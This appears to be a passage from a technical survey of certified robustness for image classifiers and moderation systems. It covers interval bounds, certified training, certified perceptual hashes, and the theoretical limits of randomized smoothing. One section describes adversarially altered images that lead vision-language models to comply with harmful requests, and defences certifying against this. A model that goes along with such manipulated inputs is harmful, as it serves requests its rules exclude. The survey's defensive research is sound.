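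The difficulty returns when the range entering a ReLU includes zero, because no single line matches the ReLU across that range. If the input v runs from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the best upper line is (v − l) × u/(u − l). At ε = 0.14, the input of b runs from −0.08 to 0.48. The upper line for b lies above the ReLU between those endpoints, so the computed lower limit of the score is −0.02, although the true minimum is 0.02. Linear bounds certify this image up to ε = 0.133.

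Branch-and-bound methods close the rest of the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then b is x₁ − x₂ and the score is at least 0.02. If x₁ is smaller, then b is 0 and the score is at least 0.22. Both limits are positive, so the image is certified at 0.14. With enough time, this procedure settles every question, but the number of cases can double with every neuron it splits. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent and adds extra constraints, called cutting planes, that tighten the bounds (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). It evaluates thousands of cases at once on a graphics card (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026).

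### Training a network to be provable

Even these verifiers fail on networks that were not trained for verification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 72.4% of test images correctly under a strong set of attacks of L-infinity size 2/255, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten test images when given 1,000 seconds for each.

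Certified training makes the bounds part of what the network learns. For each training image, the computer runs IBP and forms the worst-case scores, in which the correct category gets its lower limit and all other categories get their upper limits. The loss on these scores is at least as high as the loss on any altered image in the box. Gowal and colleagues minimise

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss,

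where κ sets the balance between accuracy and provability.

A network can lower the worst-case loss by computing the same scores in a way that gives tighter interval bounds. In the two-pixel example, a single neuron, ReLU(2x₂), would give the same score near the image. IBP would then give the exact lower limit, 0.3 − 2ε, and the certified radius would double without changing the decision. Gowal and colleagues found that training changes large networks in this way until loose bounds become fairly tight.

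They also found that training has to start as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0, and change gradually. Over many passes through the data, κ falls to one half and ε rises to its target or somewhat beyond it, since training on a larger radius than the test uses can help. In an untrained deep network, the intervals at full radius can be so wide that the worst-case loss gives little useful guidance. Later methods also start from specially scaled weights to keep the intervals from becoming too wide early in training.

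Tighter bounds usually give worse results when used for training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) attributes this to two properties besides tightness, which it calls continuity and sensitivity. Some linear methods choose between two linear lower bounds for each ReLU based on its current input range, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the choice and make the overall bound jump. Interval bounds change smoothly enough for gradient training. In CTBENCH's CIFAR-10 results, a method that trains on a mixture of interval and linear bounds has certified accuracy one point higher than plain IBP at radius 2/255, but nearly three points lower at 8/255.

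Plain IBP training has the opposite fault of constraining the network too much. Its worst-case loss penalizes combinations of values that no image can produce, and the network loses useful features as a result. Newer methods therefore mix in a loss that underestimates the worst case. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an image found by an attack. SABR runs the attack first and then applies IBP only to a small box around the result. Neither loss is a valid upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

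Two papers from 2026 add a teacher network trained on attacks. The teacher is accurate, but its robustness can't be proved. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's output probabilities, even when the new network's input is under attack, and leave the IBP part of the loss unchanged.

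### Results on general image benchmarks

The field tests nearly all these methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 coordinates. TinyImageNet has 200 categories, and its images are 64 by 64 pixels in colour, or 12,288 coordinates. Both datasets have 10,000 test images. With ordinary training, CNN7 correctly classifies 91.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 48.0% of TinyImageNet images.

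Comparisons between methods depend heavily on how well researchers tuned each one. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with the same automated search, using 300 trials per benchmark.

Another approach is to build the network so that its scores can change by at most a known amount L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of alteration. A score's distance from the threshold divided by L is then a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, notes that computing the certificate takes only one run of the network. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), is built this way for L-infinity alterations.

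The table gives certified accuracy, then clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), both in per cent. Each entry is for the version with the highest certified accuracy.

| Work | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 64.4 / 78.8 | 35.4 / 54.3 | 27.7 / 36.0 |
| De Palma, average of six runs | 64.4 / 81.6 | 35.1 / 55.2 | 27.6 / 43.9 |
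| Melis and colleagues | 65.1 / 79.2 | 35.8 / 53.7 | 28.2 / 40.1 |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 64.5 / 79.9 | 35.4 / 51.0 | 30.7 / 39.8 |
| SortNet | 56.9 / 67.7 | 40.4 / 54.8 | 18.2 / 25.7 |

A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two brightness levels. At that radius, certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about 10 to 12 percentage points. At 8/255, the drop is more than 35 points, and the network misclassifies nearly half of those images.

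Most of this loss comes from training, and very little from the final proof. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' network withstands attacks on 36.7% of test images, and the verifier certifies 35.8%, so a perfect verifier could add less than one point. Their teacher network, which nobody can certify, has a clean accuracy of 73.6% and withstands the same attacks on 42.0% of images. Compared with this teacher, the provable network is about 20 points lower in clean accuracy and 5 points lower in accuracy under attack.

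Progress at the larger radius has nearly stopped. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% at 8/255 in 2018. The 35.4% in Kaulen and colleagues' row comes from better tuning of the same basic method, and the most elaborate method since then adds half a point. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because retraining the same network can shift the result by that much. The gains at smaller radii exceed that margin. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP certifies 30.7%, compared with 21.6% for well-tuned plain IBP.

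SortNet's lead at 8/255 suggests that the ceiling there is related to ReLU networks or how researchers train them. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. Extra training images from a diffusion model raised SortNet's result there to 41.8%, according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). But SortNet is well behind at the two smaller radii.

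All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the same test images on which they report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did too, to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate tuning images, the results got worse at both radii.

The largest benchmark in De Palma's paper is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 categories. Its images have about a twelfth as many coordinates as the full-size photographs used to test smoothing. At a radius of 1/255, the best network has a clean accuracy of 28.6% and a certified accuracy of 14.1%. Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 6.1% on that benchmark in 2018.

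### What intervals can never prove

Better training may not close the gap, because interval arithmetic itself limits what can be certified. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) demonstrate such a limit in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, using three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point has a different label from the other two. An ideal classifier changes its decision halfway between neighbours, at −1 and 1, so every point has a true radius of 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent this classifier, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows IBP to certify every radius below 1 for all three points.

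The reason is similar to that in the two-pixel example. The score has to rise from zero at −1 and return to zero at 1. In a ReLU network, some parts produce the rise and others the fall, and both depend on the same input. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, IBP still includes that output among the possible ones for some interval strictly between them. Here that output is zero, the threshold, so IBP cannot rule out a changed decision even though the interval contains neither boundary.

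Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose the points lie two units apart with alternating labels. For any α up to 1, IBP cannot certify a radius of α around every point in such a network if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For a radius of 0.5, half the geometric maximum, nine points are too many.

Tighter bounds remove some of these limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can compute in a form that lets a given method find the exact output range on every box. With one input, intervals can handle every monotone function, and linear bounds can also handle every convex function. With two inputs, no finite ReLU network can compute even the maximum of x and y in a form that any method bounding one neuron at a time can analyse exactly, although the function's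 values at two corners of a box give its exact range there.

Bounding several neurons together doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that these methods face the same barrier, but also proves that there are two ways around it. One is to add a polynomial number of specially designed neurons to the network. The other is to divide the input region into pieces, much as branch-and-bound does.

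*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) is the main counterpoint to these negative results, though it predates most of them. It proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error, however small, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that error of the function's true range on every box. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the idea to the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

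The two kinds of theorem are consistent because one concerns exact bounds and the other allows a small error. In the three-point example, IBP can certify a radius of 0.99 around every point with one network and 0.999 with another, but no single network works for every radius below 1. This restriction is mild in practice, and it cannot by itself explain why certified accuracy at 8/255 remains near 36%.

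The positive theorem is of little practical help either. It shows that a suitable network exists, but not that the network is small enough to use or that training can find it. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard. The theory therefore doesn't rule out much better certified networks than today's, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

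### Interval bounds or smoothing?

A platform runs an IBP-trained classifier once per image, without voting or abstentions. Computing the certificate does not change how robust the network is.

Computing the certificate is quick only if the platform accepts the simpler bounds. For the original MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, linear bounds alone certify 51.4% of test images. Branch-and-bound raises this to 63.2% but takes far more computing. To verify their selected MTL-IBP networks at this radius, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. Their comparison of methods came out the same with the shorter limit, and they argue that the field should aim for networks that take little computing to verify.

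The greater drawback for moderation is that interval methods need a rule for every type of layer and a network trained for provability from the start, whereas smoothing can use a model the platform already has. The successful examples here are small convolutional networks. A platform that moderates with a large language model could not certify its existing model with these techniques and would have to train a replacement.

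## What has been certified for image moderation?

Yang and colleagues trained CertPHash, a small network that imitates an existing perceptual hash and is meant to replace it. It comes with proofs against evasion and, in a narrower setting, against collision. Other researchers have since used smoothing to certify the matching decisions of existing hashes and the harmlessness of a chatbot's answers about an image. Dedicated classifiers of nudity or violence still seem to have no certificates.

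### Training a network to imitate a hash

Yang and colleagues train the network to reproduce the hash that an existing system gives each image, because images have no correct hash to use as a label. The existing systems are PhotoDNA (144 numbers per hash), PDQ (256 bits) and Apple's NeuralHash (96 bits). The distance between two hashes is the sum of their absolute differences, and two images match if this distance is at most 1,800 for PhotoDNA or 90 for PDQ. Before training, they apply one or two ordinary changes, such as rotation, cropping or JPEG compression, to about half of the training images.

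The network minimises

evasion loss + λ × collision loss + μ × stability loss.

The evasion loss is an upper limit on the distance between the target hash and the hash of any altered version of the image within a box of radius ε. Bound propagation computes this limit from both interval bounds and tighter linear bounds. On its own, this loss favours hashes that barely vary between images.

The collision loss, by contrast, pushes the hashes of different images apart. For each pair of different images in a training batch, the bounds give the smallest distance L that the two hashes could have if an attacker altered both images. The loss is max(0, Δ − L), where Δ is the match threshold. When Yang and colleagues set λ to zero, the network falsely matched many more unrelated images.

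The stability loss penalises intervals that grow too wide inside the network and layers in which active and inactive ReLUs contribute unevenly. It decreases to zero as ε increases to its target. Without it, the network recognised far fewer cropped and mirrored copies.

### Forward and inverse verification

The verifier certifies an image against evasion by working forwards from pixels to hash. It computes a range for every number in the hash and adds up the largest possible deviations. Suppose a hash had only two numbers, 100 and 40, with ranges of 90 to 115 and 35 to 42. The hash could then move by at most 15 + 5 = 20, so the verifier would certify the image at a threshold of 25. The certified no-evasion rate is the share of test images that pass this check.

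The table gives this rate, in per cent, for networks that imitate PhotoDNA, with a column for each L-infinity radius. The images are 10,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40 | 57.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| On attacked images, at 8/255 | 99.96 | 97.44 | 40.66 | 0.01 |
| CertPHash, at 1/255 | 100 | 100 | 93.93 | 79.51 |
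| CertPHash, at 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On 6,000 explicit images, a CertPHash network trained at 8/255 also reached 100% at that radius, and one trained at 1/255 reached 98.25%.

These rates are far higher than the roughly 36% that the best ReLU networks certify on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, but the tasks differ. Certified accuracy counts only images that the network also classifies correctly, while the no-evasion rate requires only that the hash stay near its original value. The threshold of 1,800 is also loose, since it allows each of the hash's 144 numbers to move by 12.5 on average.

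The 0.01% result for the network trained on attacked images mostly reflects loose bounds, but that network was also easier to attack. With alterations of L2 size 3.7, slightly beyond what the 8/255 box allows, attacks evaded it on 68.8% of COCO images, compared with 1.0% for the strongest CertPHash network.

To check for collisions, the verifier works backwards from hashes to inputs. It takes all the hashes that would match a given image and computes a region containing every input that could produce one of them. If the regions of two images do not overlap, no input in the searched range matches both. This takes so much computation that Yang and colleagues ran it only on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, with a four-layer network that imitates PDQ. The certified no-collision rate was 95.41% at PDQ's threshold of 90.

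That figure is a weaker guarantee than it seems. The paper's introduction gives its radius as 8/255, but that is the radius used in training. The verifier searched only within 96/255 of each digit. A white stroke and a black background differ by nearly the full 255/255, so most other digits lie outside that range, as do most attacks that start from one of them. Yang and colleagues tried such attacks on a network with the same training radius. Starting from a different digit and changing no pixel by more than about 13/255 on average, they produced a matching hash in 21% of cases.

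The evidence on collisions for explicit images comes only from attacks. Yang and colleagues altered harmless portraits so that each matched the nearest of 6,000 explicit images. No attack on the network trained at 8/255 succeeded at 8/255, but 0.04% succeeded at 16/255 and 21% at 32/255.

### Ordinary changes and existing hash lists

People who repost banned pictures often crop, rotate or recompress them, and the certificates cover the altered picture only if it stays inside the box. A later section covers certificates for rotations and similar changes. Yang and colleagues tested such changes experimentally and reported the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a picture and its altered copy get closer hashes than two unrelated pictures do. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

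On a mixed set of explicit images and portraits, the CertPHash network trained at 8/255 averaged 0.911 over nine kinds of change, compared with 0.802 for NeuralHash. It was almost perfect under JPEG compression, but reached only 0.906 for crops and 0.759 for mirror images. CertPHash was trained on these changes, which probably explains part of its lead. The score does not depend on the match threshold, so a hash can score well and still match too many unrelated pictures at the threshold in use.

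The proofs apply to the 64-by-64 image that the network receives, not to the full-size upload. They also compare the network's hash of the altered image with its own hash of the original. Platforms hold lists of real PhotoDNA and PDQ hashes, and no certificate covers a match between one of those and a CertPHash hash. For the guarantees to apply, someone with access to the banned images would have to rehash them all. Companies share hashes to avoid sharing the images, so this may be a bigger obstacle than the training, which took 13.5 hours on one graphics card for the explicit images. The network needs no more computation to run than an uncertified one of the same size.

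### Does the certified hash still tell images apart?

In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues compared CertPHash with their own defence for PDQ, also called RD-PHash. PDQ breaks an image down into wave patterns, keeps the coarsest ones and turns each into a bit, depending on whether its strength is above or below the median. A few patterns are strong and most are weak, so most strengths lie close to the median and their bits flip easily. RD-PHash mixes the strengths with a fixed random rotation before setting the bits, which spreads the distance from the median more evenly across them. It needs fewer than ten lines of code and no training, but has no certificate.

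Jiang and colleagues measured the entropy of each hash bit across 1,000 COCO photographs. Entropy is 1 if the bit is on for half of the images and 0 if it is the same for all of them. Plain PDQ and RD-PHash both averaged 1.00. The PDQ version of CertPHash averaged 0.50 at the smaller of two training radii and 0.43 at the larger.

This loss makes unrelated images more likely to match. A bit with entropy H differs between two random images at most H/2 of the time, so at an entropy of 0.43, two unrelated photographs differ in at most 55 of the 256 bits on average, compared with 128 for plain PDQ. Yang and colleagues count any two PDQ hashes within 90 bits of each other as a match, so the average unrelated pair is well inside the threshold.

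Jiang and colleagues also attacked 400 images without access to the hashes' internals. The attacks flipped about as many bits in CertPHash as in plain PDQ, and fewer bits in RD-PHash.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retested CertPHash and found even worse results. The PDQ version matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images, at a stricter threshold of 51 bits. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9%. At that rate, an innocent upload would match about 59 entries on a list of 1,000 banned images. The 5.9% rate may not hold at the threshold of 1,800 that Yang and colleagues use for PhotoDNA, because the retest counted a difference of at most 20% as a match for every hash.

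Three researchers worked on both papers, and each paper promotes a rival defence, so the two are not independent confirmation. Yang and colleagues' own results for photographs also all come from the PhotoDNA version. For the PDQ version, though, the two tests agree with each other and with the arithmetic. A hash that matches everything cannot be evaded, so its perfect no-evasion rate means little.

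### Smoothing an existing hash

The main proposal in *Double Down on Defense*, DualShield, certifies existing hashes. It adds noise to both the upload and the banned reference image, compares their hashes, repeats this thousands of times and takes a majority vote on whether they match. The smoothing theorem then gives a radius within which no alteration of the upload can undo the match.

Sun, Kim and colleagues tested eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash and the two versions of CertPHash, on images of 512 by 512 pixels with a noise level of 0.10. They report a mean certified L2 radius of about 0.3 for all eight. With only 5,000 noisy comparisons and a failure probability of 0.001, the method can return a radius of at most 0.10 × 2.993 = 0.2993, and seven of the eight hashes average exactly that. The vote was effectively unanimous, and the true radii may be larger. The PDQ version of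 CertPHash also reaches the maximum, as would any hash that matches everything.

To get these results, DualShield also changes each reference image by up to 16/255 per pixel before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are easier to match. A photographer tracking copies of a picture can do this, but a platform looking for known abuse material cannot, because the attacker already has the original. The results without this step are therefore the ones that matter for moderation. For the six hashes other than CertPHash, the mean radius without it ranges from 0.17 for NeuralHash to 0.28, and 51% to 93% of pairs are certified at radius 0.2.

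All these radii are tiny for images of this size. Changing fewer than 1% of the colour values by one brightness level gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.3.

### Certifying that a chatbot's answer is harmless

Some attackers alter an image to make a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, break its rules. The model may refuse to explain how to rob a bank, yet comply when the same request comes with the altered image. Smoothing needs a fixed set of decisions to vote on, but a model can phrase a refusal in many different ways.

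Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this with a second model, called an oracle, that labels each answer harmful or harmless. They keep the text of the request fixed, add noise to the image many times and collect an answer for each noisy copy. The oracle's majority label is the decision, and the usual formula gives its certified radius.

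The oracle makes mistakes, so the share of answers it labels harmless, q, may differ from the share that really is harmless, p. If it mislabels a fraction ε of the answers of each kind, then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and therefore p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose sampling shows that q is at least 0.90 and the oracle errs 5% of the time (ε = 0.05). Then p is at least 0.944, and at a noise level of 0.5 the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.80. Correcting for the oracle's errors raises the radius because random errors make a large majority look smaller than it is. Seferis and colleagues conclude that an operator who doesn't know ε can safely use q, as long as q is above 0.5 and ε is below 0.5.

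This conclusion depends on the oracle making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose it labels 30% of harmful answers harmless and 1% of harmless answers harmful. If 40% of the answers are harmless, it labels 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 58% of all answers harmless. With enough samples, the method would certify the decision "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful. A weaker claim needs no assumption about the oracle's errors. If the chatbot and the oracle together are treated as the base classifier, smoothing certifies the label that the oracle gives, whether or not it is correct.

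The certificate covers the majority label, not any single answer. If 90% of the answers are harmless, a user who receives one at random has a 10% chance of getting a harmful one. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothed system returns a label, while the original model returned text, so an operator would still need a safe rule for choosing what to show.

They tested LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (11 billion) on 40 harmful requests, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. The main experiments used a noise level of 0.5 and up to 10,000 noisy copies. No radius can exceed about 1.6 with these settings. They report the radii as plots and ratios, and describe the average radius as similar to the one Cohen and colleagues found for image classifiers. LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to at least one request, so there was no harmless majority to certify.

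Much of the paper is about using fewer copies, since each one requires a full answer from a large model. When most images have clear majorities, the average radius with n copies, as a share of the radius with unlimited copies, is roughly

1 − 1.64 × z/√n,

where z is 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The experiments agreed fairly well, with 100 copies yielding about half the radius of 10,000. On four graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. A delay of 2.8 seconds might be tolerable in a chat, but the largest radius that 100 copies can certify at this noise level is about 0.75.

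All the test requests were harmful, so the experiments don't show whether the system remains useful for ordinary ones. A model that refused everything would get the largest possible radius. The certificates also don't protect the text of the request.

### Nudity, violence and AI-generated images

As of December 2026, no certificate appears to have been published for a dedicated classifier of nudity or violence, or for a detector that recognises AI-generated images without a watermark. The nearest thing to a certified content classifier is the smoothed LLaVA-Guard of Delattre and colleagues, whose radii are large mostly because its threshold is very low.

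Other image moderation classifiers have been tested against attacks but not certified. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), the widely used nudity detector NudeNet did worst. Of the images it had originally classified correctly, it got only 29% to 30% right after they were attacked. Classifiers built on large vision-language models held up best. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) detected explicit images by comparing them with labelled examples. A version of the image model CLIP trained on attacked images was right on 50.6% and 75.0% of attacked images from the two classes, while ordinary CLIP fell below 6%. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) fooled a commercial detector of generated images and found that similarly trained CLIP features helped against such attacks.

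Smoothing works with any classifier, so an operator could apply it to NudeNet, but the certified radii would be too small to be of much use. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that NudeNet's average confidence on generated images falls from 0.77 without noise to 0.68 at a noise level of 0.05, 0.51 at 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.15. With a threshold of one half, an image with an average score of 0.68 at noise level 0.05 would have a certified radius of 0.05 × 0.47 ≈ 0.02. At 0.10 the radius would be close to zero, and at 0.15 the system would let the image pass. Putting a denoiser in front of NudeNet might help as much as it did on ImageNet, but this is untested.

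Two other lines of work certify a component rather than a final decision. *LipSim* (2023) builds a measure of visual similarity that can change only by a limited amount when an image changes, and leaves copy detection to future work. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) averages a model's internal description of an image over noisy copies and certifies how similar that description stays under attack. A moderation certificate would also have to show that no change in the description within the certified limit can alter the final decision.

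Detection of AI-generated images can be certified if the model's maker watermarks them. Some companies hide a string of bits in each image their models produce, and a detector flags an image if it reads enough of those bits correctly. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) smooths the program that reads the bits and derives lower and upper limits on how many will still match after an image is altered. The lower limit protects against removing the watermark, and the upper limit protects against forging it. The guarantee doesn't help detect images from models that add no watermark.

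## Why does high dimension limit the certified radius?

An L2 radius of 1 allows very little change to each pixel of a large image. Suppose an attacker may change each of an image's d coordinates by up to ε. If every coordinate changes by the full ε, the L2 size of the alteration is √(d × ε²) = ε√d. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore covers all the attacker's options only if ε is at most

r/√d.

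For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. An L2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees robustness to changes of up to 1/388 per coordinate, or 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness level. The table gives the same conversion for smaller images, along with the L2 radius needed for a per-coordinate guarantee of 8/255.

| Colour image | d | L-infinity radius from an L2 radius of 1 | L2 radius needed for 8/255 | Lowest possible noise level |
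|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 2.3/255 | 3.5 | 0.91 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The last column assumes that all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. If only 99% of the copies agree, the full-size image needs a noise level of 5.2. Even at a noise level of 3.2, the typical change to a pixel is three times the range from black to white. The best smoothed classifiers for ImageNet already get about two thirds of photographs wrong at a noise level of 2.0.

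Ignoring the most extreme alterations would not help much. If each coordinate changes by an amount drawn uniformly at random between −ε and ε, the L2 size of the alteration is still about 0.58 × ε√d, because the squared changes add up across all d coordinates.

### Changing the noise

Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, which suits L2 alterations. One might hope that some other noise suits L-infinity alterations better. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, rule this out for a large class of noise in which each coordinate gets an independent draw from the same distribution. Their theorem covers all Lp sizes. An Lp size raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so L2 is the case p = 2 and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. For p above 2, the largest radius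 that such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as

1/d^(1/2 − 1/p),

which for L-infinity is 1/√d.

A smoothing certificate must hold for every base classifier with the same vote share p̂, so the proof can use one that sums the coordinates of its input and flags the input if the total is below a threshold. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric around zero and has standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

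1. Variances of independent draws add up, so the totals of the noisy copies vary around the image's own total with standard deviation σ√d.
2. Place the threshold at a distance c above the image's own total, so that the classifier flags a share p̂ of the copies. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how far out the threshold can be: c is at most σ√d × √(p̂/(1 − p̂)).
3. The attacker raises every coordinate by ε, which raises the total by dε.
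4. Once dε exceeds c, the altered image's own total is above the threshold. Half or more of its noisy copies are above it too, and the image loses its majority.

No L-infinity certificate can therefore exceed c/d, which is at most

(σ/√d) × √(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

For other values of p, raising every coordinate by c/d changes the input by (c/d) × d^(1/p) in Lp norm, which gives the general rate. At p = 2 the powers of d cancel, so the argument gives no limit on L2 radii that tightens as dimension grows.

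With Gaussian noise, the total follows a bell curve and c is exactly σ√d × Φ⁻¹(p̂). The limit is then σΦ⁻¹(p̂)/√d, which equals the L2 radius divided by √d, so this simple conversion gives the largest radius that the vote share alone can certify. Other noise can do little better. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent draws from any fixed distribution with finite variance approaches a bell curve, so at the same noise level the limit approaches the Gaussian one as d grows.

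The limit is much stricter for some kinds of noise, such as the uniform noise that Kumar and colleagues analyze. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1. If the attacker shifts every coordinate by t, a noisy copy of the altered image falls within the range of noise around the original with probability (1 − t/2)^d. A base classifier could flag everything inside that range and nothing outside it. Its vote to flag the original image would be unanimous, but for a full-size image, a shift of about 0.002/255 would bring the vote below one half.

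Independent draws are not essential to the result. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any distribution, including noise whose coordinates depend on each other. Suppose the noise guarantees, for every possible base classifier, that changes of up to ε per coordinate cannot alter a decision that leads the vote by more than δ. Then the expected squared L2 size of the noise is at least

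(ε²d²/800) × (1 − δ)/δ².

The noise's average variance over the d coordinates must grow in proportion to d. A further theorem shows that the growth affects at least 99% of the coordinates, so the noise cannot be confined to a few unimportant pixels.

The proof depends on how much the noise around two images overlaps. Suppose an attacker may change an image x to x + v. If the noise around x and the noise around x + v overlapped too little, some base classifier could vote differently on the two images, which would break the guarantee. The noise must therefore spread along v by an amount comparable to v's length, which is ε√d when every coordinate changes by the full ε. Blum and colleagues show that at least d/2 such directions are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared spreads along these directions add up to a total of order d × ε²d.

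The growth rate matters more here than the constant, which is very loose. For a full-size image, ε = 8/255 and a lead of 0.5, the formula requires typical noise of at least 0.61 per coordinate, while Gaussian smoothing would need a noise level of 18. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a different kind of noise that works at a much lower level, but that level would still have to grow with √d. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying L2 robustness and dividing the radius by √d is close to the best smoothing can do for L-infinity.

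### Do L2 radii shrink too?

Several papers state that L2 radii also fall as 1/√d. The claim goes back to Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, who studied continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, repeat it as the motivation for a new method. The bound is

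r < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(p̂),

where Ψ⁻¹(p̂) is the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a share p̂ of the noise. (The full formula also divides p̂ by a number within a millionth of 1.)

For Gaussian noise, the other factor in the bound cancels the 1/√d. Saremi and Srivastava (2020) point out in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* that high-dimensional Gaussian noise lies close to a sphere of radius σ√d. For a full-size image and σ = 0.5, nearly every draw has a length within 1.5 of 194. The ball that contains 99.9% of the noise therefore has a radius only slightly above σ√d, and the bound comes to 5.2σ for a 32-by-32 image and 5.0σ for a full-size one. The certified radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.1σ, is the same for both.

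For Gaussian noise at a fixed level, the bound limits the L2 radius to about 5σ. This has little practical effect, because the number of noisy copies already keeps certified radii below that.

The radius declines with dimension when the total length of the noise is fixed instead. Wu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both set σ = 1/√d when they plot the Gaussian bound, which keeps the total length near 1. The noise level then falls as the image grows, and the radius falls with it. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies √d by 7, so a noise level of 0.5 would drop to about 0.07. An operator has no obvious reason to lower the noise this way, since a larger picture isn't harder to recognise under the same noise per pixel.

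Certification may even become easier as image resolution increases. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) recounts an argument from Cohen and colleagues that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a k by k block of identical pixels, averaging each block reduces independent noise by a factor of k. A classifier that averages first can therefore tolerate a noise level k times as high, and its L2 radius also grows by a factor of k. Since √d grows by the same factor, the L-infinity radius stays the same.

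In practice, certified L2 radii do not increase on large datasets even though d does, so the L-infinity radii are low, according to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, a 2022 paper on a variant of the method. ImageNet photographs contain finer detail than enlarged small pictures would, and the classifier has to distinguish more categories.

### A limit on the proof method

The theorems so far limit what one can prove from a vote share, but they do not show that every classifier for large images is fragile. For example, suppose a classifier flags an image if the first colour value is above 0.5, and that value is 0.9 in a given image. No change of less than 0.4 per coordinate can alter the decision, so the true L-infinity radius is 0.4, or 102/255, for an image of any size.

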